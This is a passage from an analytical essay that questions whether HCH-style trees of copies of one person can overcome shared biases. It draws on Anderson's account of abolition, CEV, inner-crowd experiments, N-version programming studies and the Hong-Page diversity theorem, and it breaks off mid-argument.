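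This condition excludes one natural reading of HCH, as the definition of Hugh's enlightened judgment. If the right answer for Hugh is whatever his tree concludes, the tree can't be wrong and a jury theorem doesn't apply. We can call Hugh's prejudice an error only by a standard from outside the tree. One candidate is what Hugh would think if he had lived longer and known more tenants. Another is what everyone affected could accept, in which case the tenants' objections count even if no amount of experience would persuade Hugh. The same verdict could meet one of these standards and fail the other.

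Some moral mistakes are wrong on almost any moral view, such as applying a principle to one group of people and forgetting it for another. Condorcet, who is known for the jury theorem, may have made this mistake. In the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, the philosopher explains that Condorcet wanted to abolish slavery gradually because he feared that immediate freedom would wreck the economy and ruin the slaveholders. Under his plan, most people born into slavery at the time would have stayed enslaved for decades. But he wanted women to have equal rights at once, because their rights were being violated. Anderson attributes the difference to bias.

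Condorcet could have replied that he foresaw an economic collapse in one case but not the other. That justifies the delay only if the slaveholders' losses outweigh decades of freedom for the people they enslaved, which is hard to reconcile with his own view that slavery violated those people's rights. Copies of Condorcet might well have noticed this problem if one of them had compared the two arguments, but that copy would first have had to think of doing so.

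### The captain and the people in the hold

John Newton captained a slave ship before he became a priest and wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says Anderson opens a lecture on moral progress with Newton's life. Newton raped, tortured and killed people on his voyages, and although he was deeply religious, he had no moral scruples about it. He looked back on it with horror only later, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the slave trade. Christian Today's *#MeToo* quotes his explanation: "inattention and interest prevented, for a time, the evil from being perceived."

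Newton would have made a terrible template when he was a slave ship captain. His tree would have had plenty of facts, since he knew conditions on the ships better than almost anyone in Britain, and it could have spent a million years of work on the Bible. But every node would have been a man who saw those conditions daily and didn't think they were wrong, so the nodes would all have agreed with each other.

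Anderson's explanation is that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right, and that arguing among themselves does little to correct this. They need criticism from the people they harm, in a form they can't ignore. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how this happened in Britain. Local groups flooded Parliament with petitions, and people of different classes and religions boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the movement for a while, but activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic revived it. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

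Anderson's best example of evidence from below comes from the United States. Slaveholders there wrote many volumes arguing that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Meanwhile, slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south in any numbers asking to be enslaved. A tree made up of slaveholders could have looked up how many people escaped. But only people with other interests could provide that evidence, by escaping and by writing testimonies as former slaves, and the tree would still have had to believe the testimonies.

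These examples draw on Anderson's theory of moral inquiry, in which moral principles are rules for living together that everyone could accept. She holds that what other people can accept is partly a factual question, which nobody can answer just by thinking about it on their own. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, calls the alternative "experiments in living", where people try out new arrangements and see whether they can live with them. This would be the closest moral philosophy comes to checking an estimate by timing the drive to the airport. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help set them up and interpret the results.

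If Anderson is right about what morality is, copies of one person can't complete a moral inquiry, however wise that person is. Someone who thinks careful reasoning can discover moral truths would draw a weaker conclusion. On that view, the petitions and boycotts mainly made people like Newton pay attention, and a good enough thinker might not need them.

The history can't settle this. Almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, so abolition is easy to recognize as progress in hindsight. Anderson herself asks, in the abstract of a talk at Ohio State University, how anyone can know that people learned something rather than just changed their minds, without assuming that today's beliefs are correct. Movements from below can also be reactionary, as the University of Bath's summary notes. Still, the case seems to show that a sincere, reflective and well-informed person can have an enormous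 moral blind spot for years, which is worrying when every deliberator is a copy of one person.

### Hugh investigates himself

A careful template knows all this. Hugh may well suspect that twenty years as a landlord have affected his judgment, and he can tell some of his copies to look for the resulting errors. One copy could list the questions a tenant would ask. Another could check the reports to see whether each side had to meet the same standard of proof.

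Copies are better than ordinary people for testing whether someone has a particular prejudice. Suppose Hugh wonders whether he is less willing to believe a tenant with a foreign name. He can give a thousand copies the same file, with a local name in half of the files and a foreign name in the other half. If 60 percent of the first group side with the tenant and 45 percent of the second group do, the name is almost certainly the reason for the 15-point difference, since chance differences between two groups of 500 are typically about 3 points. Ordinary people can't run this experiment on themselves, because they remember the first file when they read the second. Although the prejudice still doesn't cancel, HCH lets Hugh measure it and then correct for it, an advantage missing from the argument that shared prejudices never cancel.

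The test works only for prejudices that Hugh already half suspects, since he has to decide which detail to change. He also has to agree that the detail shouldn't matter. If Newton's copies had reacted differently to a cargo of Africans and a cargo of Englishmen when he was a captain, he might have thought the difference was justified.

Newton blamed both inattention and self-interest. A single node with the right question could cure inattention, and a big tree has plenty of nodes to spare for odd questions. Self-interest is harder to deal with, because it gives every copy a reason to dismiss what those questions turn up. It might help that a copy in a tree doesn't collect any rent. But Hugh would still be deciding what landlords like himself may do, and people usually favor their own side even when they don't personally profit.

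### "Then our own research is doomed too"

Defenders of HCH can answer the objection about prejudice the same way they answer the one about attractors. If alignment researchers could work out how to build AI safely given enough time, a sufficiently large and accurate tree of their copies should be able to as well. If a flaw in how they think makes the tree fail, it would make their own research fail too, so the flaw is not an objection to HCH in particular.

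A good reply to complaints about common bias is that replacing the tree with a conference won't help if everybody working on the problem makes the same mistake.

It is much weaker against personal bias, because the word "our" is ambiguous. Many people do the research, and some of them dislike one another's ideas and say so. If one of them becomes the template, the fair comparison is with that one person spending a few million years with nobody to talk to. Few people would expect that to improve their judgment on every subject. Critics have called HCH a "psychological monoculture" for this reason, after a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

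The obvious answer is to copy the whole research community, including the people who disagree with each other. That would again allow comparison between different people's judgments, but the proposal would then rely on a group's judgment instead of one person's, and copying a group would have its own drawbacks.

Even with the whole community in the tree, some corrections come from outside any group of thinkers. Researchers run experiments that fail, and they publish recommendations that other people refuse to follow. A tree keeps some of these corrections if it can order experiments and wait for the results, and none if it only thinks. The reply also establishes, at best, that HCH is no worse than the research it imitates, which leaves open whether that research is good enough to act on.

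### All of humanity, extrapolated

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal, differs from HCH on both points that cause trouble here. It draws on everyone instead of one template, and it is based on what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. HCH uses Hugh as he is, in the hope that a procedure will improve on him. CEV includes the improvement in its definition, which is a stronger guarantee in theory but gives less idea of how to achieve it.

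CEV deals well with personal bias. Tenants' sympathy for tenants offsets landlords' sympathy for landlords, and among eight billion people most such biases practically average out. An eighteenth-century CEV would have given enslaved people the same weight as Newton, so someone in the pool would have objected to slavery.

For shared biases, CEV has to rely on the extrapolation instead. This should work for biases that come from ignorance or haste, since the extrapolated people have neither. It's much less clear that it works for a bias that is part of who people want to be. Newton knew the facts and had time to think on his voyages. Whether a better-informed Newton would have turned against the trade depends on whether the extrapolation follows his wish to be a good Christian or his wish to be a successful captain.

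Requiring people's wishes to cohere may even make shared biases harder to spot. In CEV, an AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Personal biases tend to drop out because they conflict, but a bias that everyone shares produces agreement. To the people who share it, it looks exactly like a moral truth that everyone has recognized.

It is hard to say how often all of humanity has been wrong about something, partly because no one would have pointed out the error. Acceptance of slavery comes fairly close to a universal error. The historian Christopher Brown said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people in many earlier civilizations questioned slavery and that slaves periodically attacked it, but that no lasting moral campaign against it existed anywhere until the British one of the 1700s. Acceptance wasn't strictly universal, since the slaves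 who rebelled plainly didn't share it. But Brown's account suggests that many separate societies can go thousands of years without turning scattered objections into a correction.

Anderson's way of correcting bias depends on people who can refuse to go along, as the slaves could, but some of those whom humanity may be treating badly can't do that in any organized way. If people everywhere care too little about the suffering of animals, for instance, the animals can't organize a protest, and CEV as Yudkowsky framed it wouldn't consult them. Correcting the bias would then depend on whether humans who knew more and thought faster came to care about animals on their own.

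## One person answering from several perspectives

An easy way to get copies of Hugh to disagree more is to give them different instructions. Whoever sets up the tree could tell one copy to judge the deposit case as a landlord, another to judge it as a tenant, and a third to assume that the first two are wrong. Their answers would probably vary more, but they would not necessarily be more accurate. Some evidence on whether they would be comes from ordinary people who answered the same question twice.

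### Asking the same person again

In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions with numerical answers, then unexpectedly asked them for a second, different guess at each. One group guessed again immediately, and the other three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after the delay.

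A second guess from the same person helped little compared with asking somebody else. In *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, Rauhut and Lorenz (2011) report that two immediate guesses from one person were worth 1.11 guesses from different people, and two delayed guesses were worth 1.32. Vul and Pashler treated this gain as constant, so that every further guess from the same person adds, say, 0.11 of another person's guess. A hundred guesses from one person would then be worth about twelve people's. Rauhut and Lorenz objected that a person's guesses settle around that person's own bias, so each further guess must add less.

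The earlier formula for common bias, personal bias and noise shows where the gain stops. The expected squared error of *k* answers from one randomly chosen person is *b*² + τ² + σ²/*k*, which approaches *b*² + τ² as *k* grows. For *T* different people who answer once each, it is *b*² + (τ² + σ²)/*T*. Setting the two equal gives

τ² = (τ² + σ²)/*T*, so *T* = 1 + σ²/τ².

The common bias doesn't affect the comparison because neither method removes it. If noise has half the variance of personal bias, then any number of answers from one person is worth no more than one answer each from 1.5 people.

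Van Dolder and van den Assem derived this ceiling and measured it with data from a Dutch casino chain. In each of three years, visitors guessed how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass, and those who guessed closest shared €100,000. Visitors made nearly 1.2 million guesses, and many guessed more than once. After removing the effect of learning over time, van Dolder and van den Assem found that the variance of personal bias was about twice that of noise.

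| Measured by | Answers from one person | Worth this many different people |
|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Two, immediately | 1.11 |
| Vul and Pashler | Two, three weeks apart | 1.32 |
| Rauhut and Lorenz | Two in a row | 1.1 |
| Rauhut and Lorenz | Unlimited (extrapolated) | 1.28 |
| Van Dolder and van den Assem | Five | 1.34–1.41 |
| Van Dolder and van den Assem | Unlimited (extrapolated) | 1.46–1.57 |
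| Van Dolder and van den Assem | Unlimited, with very long delays (extrapolated) | 1.75–1.99 |

Rauhut and Lorenz got their figures by asking students in Zurich for five guesses in a row at facts about Switzerland. The extrapolated value ranged from 0.88 to 2.70 across questions. The formula doesn't allow values below 1, so at least some people weren't simply drawing fresh guesses from a fixed distribution. Rauhut and Lorenz suspected that people convince themselves that their first guess is right or make increasingly wild ones.

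The casino figures may slightly overstate the benefit of self-averaging. Only the closest guess won, so a player with several entries had a reason to spread them out, and that spread would look like noise. All the players also looked at the same glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect personal bias to matter more, and the ceiling on self-averaging to be lower, on questions where people differ in more than eyesight and geometry, and the deposit case is surely such a question.

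### Does waiting help?

In the casino data, the correlation between a player's first two guesses fell from above 0.8 for simultaneous guesses to about 0.5 for guesses several weeks apart. Averaging reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent for simultaneous guesses and by about 30 percent for guesses more than five weeks apart.

How this matters for copies depends on the cause. Players may have remembered their first guess and stayed close to it. Fresh copies of Hugh would avoid this problem without any delay, because none of them has seen another's guess. But a person's way of judging the glass may instead drift over the weeks. Copies made on the same afternoon would then share that week's error, and it would help to copy Hugh several times over a few months.

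The benefit of waiting is uncertain. The casino's players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Steegen and colleagues repeated Vul and Pashler's experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014) and didn't find a benefit from waiting.

Waiting between answers also did not clearly help in a recent experiment with yes-or-no answers. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, had 113 people judge three times whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. A single answer was right 81.8 percent of the time. Combining one person's three answers raised this to 84.0 percent, while combining answers from three different people raised it to 88.5 percent. A second group did the task once a week and gained about as much from combining their own answers as people who did it in one sitting.

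Carragher and Hancock's participants also became more inclined to answer "same" as the session went on, and averaging each person's answers did not correct for this. When the photographs showed two different people, first answers were right 78.7 percent of the time, but each person's three answers combined were right only 75.8 percent.

A well-trained template would gain the least from averaging several answers. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging a person's own guesses helped at first. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave almost the same answer each time, so averaging their own guesses no longer helped, though averaging across people still did.

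### "Assume that your first estimate is off the mark"

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get a more useful second answer by telling people to argue with themselves. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then simply dated the events again. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give a new estimate.

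A second estimate can be useful even if it's less accurate than the first. If a drive takes 40 minutes and Hugh first says 50, averaging his two estimates helps as long as the second is between 10 and 50. The second can be almost three times as far off as the first if it errs in the other direction, but it has to be more accurate than the first if it errs in the same direction.

By Herzog and Hertwig's measure, averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 4.1 percent with the special instructions and 0.3 percent without them. Averaging with another student's estimate reduced it by 7.1 percent. They concluded that a person's second, contrary opinion is worth about half as much as somebody else's opinion.

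White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013), reanalyzed the data and disagreed. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question, then taken each student's median improvement across questions. Students without the special instructions repeated their first answer exactly about 20 percent of the time, and every repeat counts as zero improvement, so the median was zero for 29 of the 51 students. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

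Herzog and Hertwig's (2013) reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. They argued that the purpose was to get people to stop repeating themselves, so it makes no sense to prefer a measure that ignores this. That is a fair defense of their measure, but an effect that appears on one reasonable measure and vanishes on another seems too fragile to design a tree around.

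### Answering as a friend who disagrees

Another instruction is to answer as somebody else. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* (2022), Van de Calseyde and Efendić reported five experiments with 6,425 participants. The average of a person's two estimates was more accurate when they made the second from the perspective of someone they often disagree with. But Fiechter reanalyzed the data in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* (2024) and argued that the benefit was an illusion. The original analysis hadn't allowed for the instruction helping on some questions and hurting on others, so a few favorable questions could look like a general effect.

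Van de Calseyde and Efendić responded to the criticism by running three new experiments, each with more questions than their earlier ones. In *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025), 2,884 people estimated percentages, such as China's share of the world's tea production. Some then made an ordinary second guess, while others pictured a friend with very different views and answered as that friend.

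Answering as the friend made people's second estimates differ more from their first. The correlation between the two was 0.33, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for people who just guessed again. Yet only one of the three experiments showed an overall gain in accuracy over an ordinary second guess, and that result was shaky. In the first two experiments, which used 120 questions, the friend's perspective did better on 67 and 73 percent of the hardest quarter of the questions, but on only 37 and 30 percent of the easiest quarter.

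A random number would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that imagining a friend helps people with hard questions. When a guess is far off, almost any change away from it is likely to help. Suppose the right answer is 50 percent and someone's first guess is 10. Averaging this guess with a number drawn at random between 0 and 100 reduces the expected squared error from 1,600 to about 608. If the first guess is 45, averaging raises the error from 25 to about 215.

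Van de Calseyde and Efendić acknowledge that people may have given a radically different number without imagining anybody's view. Their earlier poster, *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds* (2020), also fits this explanation. They reported that the method did much worse when the right answer was close to 0 or 100 percent, where a large change in the estimate usually overshoots.

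To use the method, a tree would also need a way to identify the questions Hugh finds hard. It could measure how much his copies disagree before they get any special instructions. That might work for questions where he is unsure, but his copies will agree closely wherever he has a strong prejudice, so those questions would look easy.

### What it would take to beat the ceiling

Making the answers more varied isn't enough to make their average more accurate. Suppose the drive to the airport takes 40 minutes and Hugh's copies say 55 on average. If different instructions lead half of them to say 65 and the other half to say 45, the average is still 55.

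To help, an instruction has to change the bias itself. Hugh may remember that on each of his last three trips he spent 15 minutes at the gate with nothing to do, but not think of this when he makes an estimate. If half of the copies are asked "How early were you last time?" and so say 45, while the rest still say 55, the average is 50. Adding more uninstructed copies could not have done this, because the improvement comes from knowledge that Hugh had but wasn't using.

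This can be added to the formula. Suppose part of a person's bias depends on which memories and arguments they happen to use, with variance ω², while the rest stays the same under any instruction, with variance κ². Together they make up the personal bias, so τ² = κ² + ω². Many copies with many different perspectives average out both ω² and the noise. This leaves an expected squared error of *b*² + κ², and the ceiling becomes

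*T* = (κ² + ω² + σ²)/κ² = 1 + (ω² + σ²)/κ².

In the earlier journey example, personal bias and noise both had a variance of 400, so averaging any number of one person's answers was worth at most two people answering once each. If half of the bias variance depends on perspective, answering from many perspectives raises that limit to 800/200 = 4. This assumes that each perspective is as accurate as Hugh's usual one and that their errors are unrelated, which is optimistic.

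A higher ceiling doesn't always mean greater accuracy, though. Doubling the variance of the noise in the journey example raises the original ceiling from two people to three, but a large group of copies is no more accurate than before. The ceiling rises only because each person has become less reliable, so it takes more of them to match one person's many answers.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a person's bias depends on perspective. Herzog and Hertwig collected only two estimates per person, as did Van de Calseyde and Efendić, who doubt that one person could manage several disagreeing perspectives in a row. Copies wouldn't have this problem, since each would need to take only one. A tree of copies could therefore do better than these experiments suggest, at least on questions where Hugh knows more than he uses. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* suggests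 one way to draw out such knowledge, estimating a quantity from its parts, which an HCH tree does anyway when it divides a question.

### The tenant in a landlord's head

In the deposit case, a copy of Hugh who has to argue for the tenant can help because he may remember that carpets wear out, or that he once skipped the inspection before a tenant moved in. Hugh knows these things but has little reason to think of them when he takes the landlord's side.

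But the copy can't remember being a tenant. Tenants may often stay quiet about a stain on the first day because they're afraid of losing the apartment. If none of them ever told Hugh this, no instruction will make the copy recall it. He can guess, but he has nothing to check the guess against, and it may look like testimony by the time it reaches the top node as "the tenant's view".

The imagined tenant also has whatever faults Hugh believes tenants have. If Hugh thinks they exaggerate, his tenant will exaggerate, and the copy who judges the case will notice. Hugh could become more confident in the landlord's case because he has heard the tenant's side and found it weak, even though he wrote both sides.

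People can misjudge how even members of their own group would react. PsyPost described an experiment in which people who had changed their minds on a political issue expected harsher judgments from a member of their own party than party members actually gave. Two months later, the researchers reminded some of them of their change of mind, and only those people still overestimated how harsh the reaction would be. Their predictions apparently depended on what they had in mind at the time.

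Hugh's copies could correct some of this by reading letters from real tenants. The tree would then contain information that Hugh didn't have, but that information would come from the tenants.

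## When different people make different mistakes

If tenants have the missing information, somebody who has rented for twenty years could replace one copy of Hugh in the tree for the deposit case. This protects against Hugh's mistakes only if the tenant gets different questions wrong. Engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s for computer programs, where they had a similar choice between copies of one program and programs written by different people.

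A second copy of a program gives no protection against a mistake in its design, because both copies fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a majority vote decides the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with it again now that AI models write code cheaply. The method was attractive because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million if their failures were independent.

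### The chance of failing together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this arithmetic is too optimistic. Imagine all the programs that the available programmers might write for a task, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. If two teams work without any contact, their programs both fail on that particular input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that may arise gives

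P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence would give. The second is the variance in how hard the inputs are, so it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

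The variance can matter a lot even when failures are rare. In one hypothetical population of programs, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold if they failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough with independent failures.

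The same reasoning shows what a tree gains by replacing a copy with another person. Let θ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) be the probability that person *i* gets question *x* wrong, and let θ(*x*) now be its average over everyone who might join the tree. Two copies of person *i* both get the question wrong with probability θ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)². Averaged over the people who might become the template, this is

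θ(*x*)² + the variance of θ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) between people.

Two different people, picked at random, are both wrong with probability θ(*x*)². Replacing the second copy with a different person therefore lowers the probability that both are wrong by exactly the variance between people on that question. This reduction is never negative, but it is zero on any question that misleads everybody equally.

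Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58 percent of the time, so two copies of it also fail together 0.58 percent of the time. Two separately written programs fail together less often, 0.37 percent of the time, but that is still much closer to the rate for copies than to the 0.003 percent expected if they failed independently.

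Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They supposed that the two teams use different methods, such as different programming languages, so that each method has its own hard inputs. If θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the failure probabilities under the two methods,

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] · E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

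Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in data from one experiment. But Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

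### Ten types of question

Suppose a tree faces ten equally common types of yes-or-no question. Hugh always gets two types wrong and the rest right, and so does a second person. Each is wrong 20 percent of the time, so independent errors would coincide 4 percent of the time. What actually happens depends on which types they get wrong:

| Blind spots | Both wrong | They disagree | Wrong if a coin settles disagreements |
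|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: 1 and 2 for both | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Overlapping: 1 and 2, 2 and 3 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Disjoint: 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 0% | 40% | 20% |

When blind spots don't overlap, somebody always has the right answer. But the last column never changes, because a right answer somewhere in the tree helps only if there is a way to identify it. Reactor safety systems avoid this problem because either of two programs can shut the reactor down, and an unnecessary shutdown does little harm. In the deposit case, wrongly siding with the tenant is as much a mistake as wrongly siding with the landlord. The disagreement is still useful because it shows the top node where to look harder, and two copies of Hugh would never have produced it.

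A third person can settle disagreements by voting, but different blind spots don't always make a majority more accurate. Suppose Hugh is wrong on types 1 and 2, the second person on 2 and 3, and the third on 1 and 3. Two of them are wrong on each of these three types, so the majority is wrong 30 percent of the time, compared with only 20 percent for three copies of Hugh. If no two people shared a blind spot, the majority would never be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues make the same general point about software. In systems that need two working programs out of three, using different methods can be worse than using the same one, even if all the methods are equally reliable.

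### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

We need experiments to find out how much real blind spots overlap. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor based on simulated radar readings. The students all worked from the same carefully tested specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed its own set of 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million test cases. They compared the results with the output of a reference program that researchers in an earlier experiment had run on several million test cases.

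Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The excess was about a hundred standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson confidently rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

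They found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two ways they can. Having the same teachers doesn't explain these mistakes, since a program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of the same mistakes as others. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

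Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The programs were short and the programmers were students, so the exact numbers may not apply to industry. But Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main conclusion.

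Littlewood and colleagues argue that the result is not a reason to give up on separate programs, though many people took it as one. Knight and Leveson also examined every possible group of three from the 27 programs, with a majority vote in each group. On average, these groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs. Separate programs can fail together more often than chance would predict and still do so much less often than copies. But the tenfold gain is an average, and some single programs were more reliable than some groups of three. Six of the programs never failed, and anyone who could have identified one of them would have done best to use it alone.

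Rare joint failures are almost impossible to measure in advance. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, so if the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the real rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably still not produce a single joint failure. The same problem would arise with a tree whose rare mistakes were very harmful. A clean record can't show that two careful people's worst errors are unrelated, so supporting that claim would require some knowledge of why they make those errors.

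### Crowds that share a bias

Human crowds can share a bias even when they have money at stake. In an experiment published in 2011, Joseph Simmons and colleagues had American football fans wager more than $20,000 over a season. The fans bet against a point spread, predicting whether the favorite would win by more than a given number of points. The researchers set the spreads so that the favorite was usually the worse bet. Most of the crowd's predictions still went to the favorites, even when the fans knew how the spreads had been set, and the bias grew over the season.

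When the fans were instead asked to estimate how many points each team would win or lose by, the crowd's predictions were not biased. "Who will win?" is easy to answer by intuition, and the fans apparently let that answer decide the bet. This is some evidence against the idea that correcting a shared bias requires different people, since asking the same fans a different question helped and recruiting more fans wouldn't have. A tree of copies could change the question just as easily, if the template thought to do it.

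*When is a crowd wise?* reanalyzed the same data and found that the crowd wasn't particularly accurate, but was more accurate than its individual members in every condition of the experiment. This is compatible with Simmons and colleagues' finding that the crowd of fans was biased. For squared errors and a plain average, the diversity prediction theorem guarantees that even a biased crowd does at least as well as a randomly picked member does on average.

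A group that decides by majority can also magnify its members' bias. In 1996, the psychologists Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer reviewed the research on whether groups are less biased than individuals. They found that the answer depends on the kind of bias, how the group reaches its decision and how its members lean to begin with.

A small calculation shows why the members' starting point matters. Suppose 11 jurors vote independently, and some gossip about the defendant makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to convict:

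| Case against the defendant | Each juror convicts | Majority convicts | Effect of gossip on the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 50%, or 60% with gossip | 50%, or 75% with gossip | 25 points |
| Very weak | 10%, or 20% with gossip | 0.03%, or 1.2% with gossip | About 1 point |

The vote makes the effect of the gossip two and a half times as large in the balanced case and almost eliminates it in the weak case. These jurors are different people who make separate mistakes, but the vote still magnifies the bias they share, as it would among copies. Different people have an advantage over copies only if the gossip doesn't affect some of them or makes some of them less willing to convict.

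### Does diversity beat ability?

A well-known theorem seems to favor mixed groups much more strongly. Lu Hong and Scott Page published it in 2004, and people often sum it up as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns the search for the best of several possible solutions, where each person has a fixed way of improving whatever solution they receive. Romaniega illustrates it with four solutions and three problem solvers, here with names added:

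| Starting solution | Value | Hugh turns it into | Iris turns it into | Tom turns it into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, Hugh reaches a value of 0.75, while Iris and Tom each reach about 0.69. Hugh is the best individual, but he can't improve on b, so a million copies of him that start from a will all stop at b. Hugh and Iris together always find the best solution. For example, from a, Hugh moves to b, Iris then moves to c, and Hugh moves from there to d.

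The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Everyone values the solutions in the same way, no two solutions are equally good, and one is the best.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse, so everyone leaves the best one alone.
- Working on a solution a second time never helps the person who has just worked on it.
- Every person fails to find the best solution from at least one starting point.
- For every solution except the best, somebody can improve it.
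- One person has a higher average result than anyone else.
- The members of a group take turns until none of them can improve the solution.
- The groups come from a pool with unlimited copies of each person.

Hong and Page proved that, for some group and pool sizes, a randomly selected group will then do better than an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. The pool is so large that these best individuals are all copies of the best person, so the theorem in effect compares a mixed group with a group of clones.

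In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as first published, because it lacked the assumption that no two solutions are equally good. Suppose b and c are equally good, and Iris turns b into c while Tom turns c back into b. They can go back and forth forever without reaching d. Adding the assumption repairs the theorem, but Thompson considered the repaired version trivial, with "no mathematical interest and little content". If somebody can always improve on the current solution and nobody ever makes it worse, a group with enough different people is bound to find the best one.

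Romaniega agrees and shows that, under the same assumptions, a large enough random group always finds the best solution and its members all agree on it. No real committee works like this, which counts against the assumptions. Romaniega also proves a similar theorem without clones, using assumptions meant to be more realistic, in which ability beats diversity.

Most of the replies to Thompson concern the computer simulations that Hong and Page published alongside the theorem. Random groups did well in these too, and Thompson attributed this to randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019 and argued that the dispute shows a need to define and measure diversity more clearly. Supporters can also say that every model simplifies, and that this one isolates a real problem, since the most capable people may all get stuck in the same place.

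In this example, Iris and Tom, two weaker solvers with different weaknesses, outperform any number of copies of Hugh, the strongest. They can get from a or b to c without his help, so their average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1)/4, or about 0.81, compared with Hugh's 0.75. Romaniega therefore goes too far in claiming that a group can't outperform the best solver in the example unless it includes that solver.

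Clones look artificial in a theorem about parliaments or companies. HCH does consist of clones, but the theorem leaves out how they work together. Romaniega imagines a magic wand that can produce either one or a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on a very hard problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, the other 99 would make no difference, but in an HCH tree they would divide the problem and build on each other's results. The theorem therefore applies best where dividing the work doesn't help because the same gap in Hugh's thinking affects every part.

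The theorem also assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, which excludes most of the cases that make shared errors dangerous. A landlord who reviews a correct verdict for the tenant may well overturn it, and a newcomer with prejudices of their own may too. If people can make solutions worse, someone who could improve Hugh's worst answers might also spoil his best ones, and we can't tell from the theorem which effect is larger.

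### Who is worth adding

Adding a different person can clearly make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose Hugh is right 90 percent of the time, and two newcomers, whose errors are independent of his and of each other's, are right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right if Hugh is right and at least one newcomer agrees with him, or if Hugh is wrong and both newcomers outvote him:

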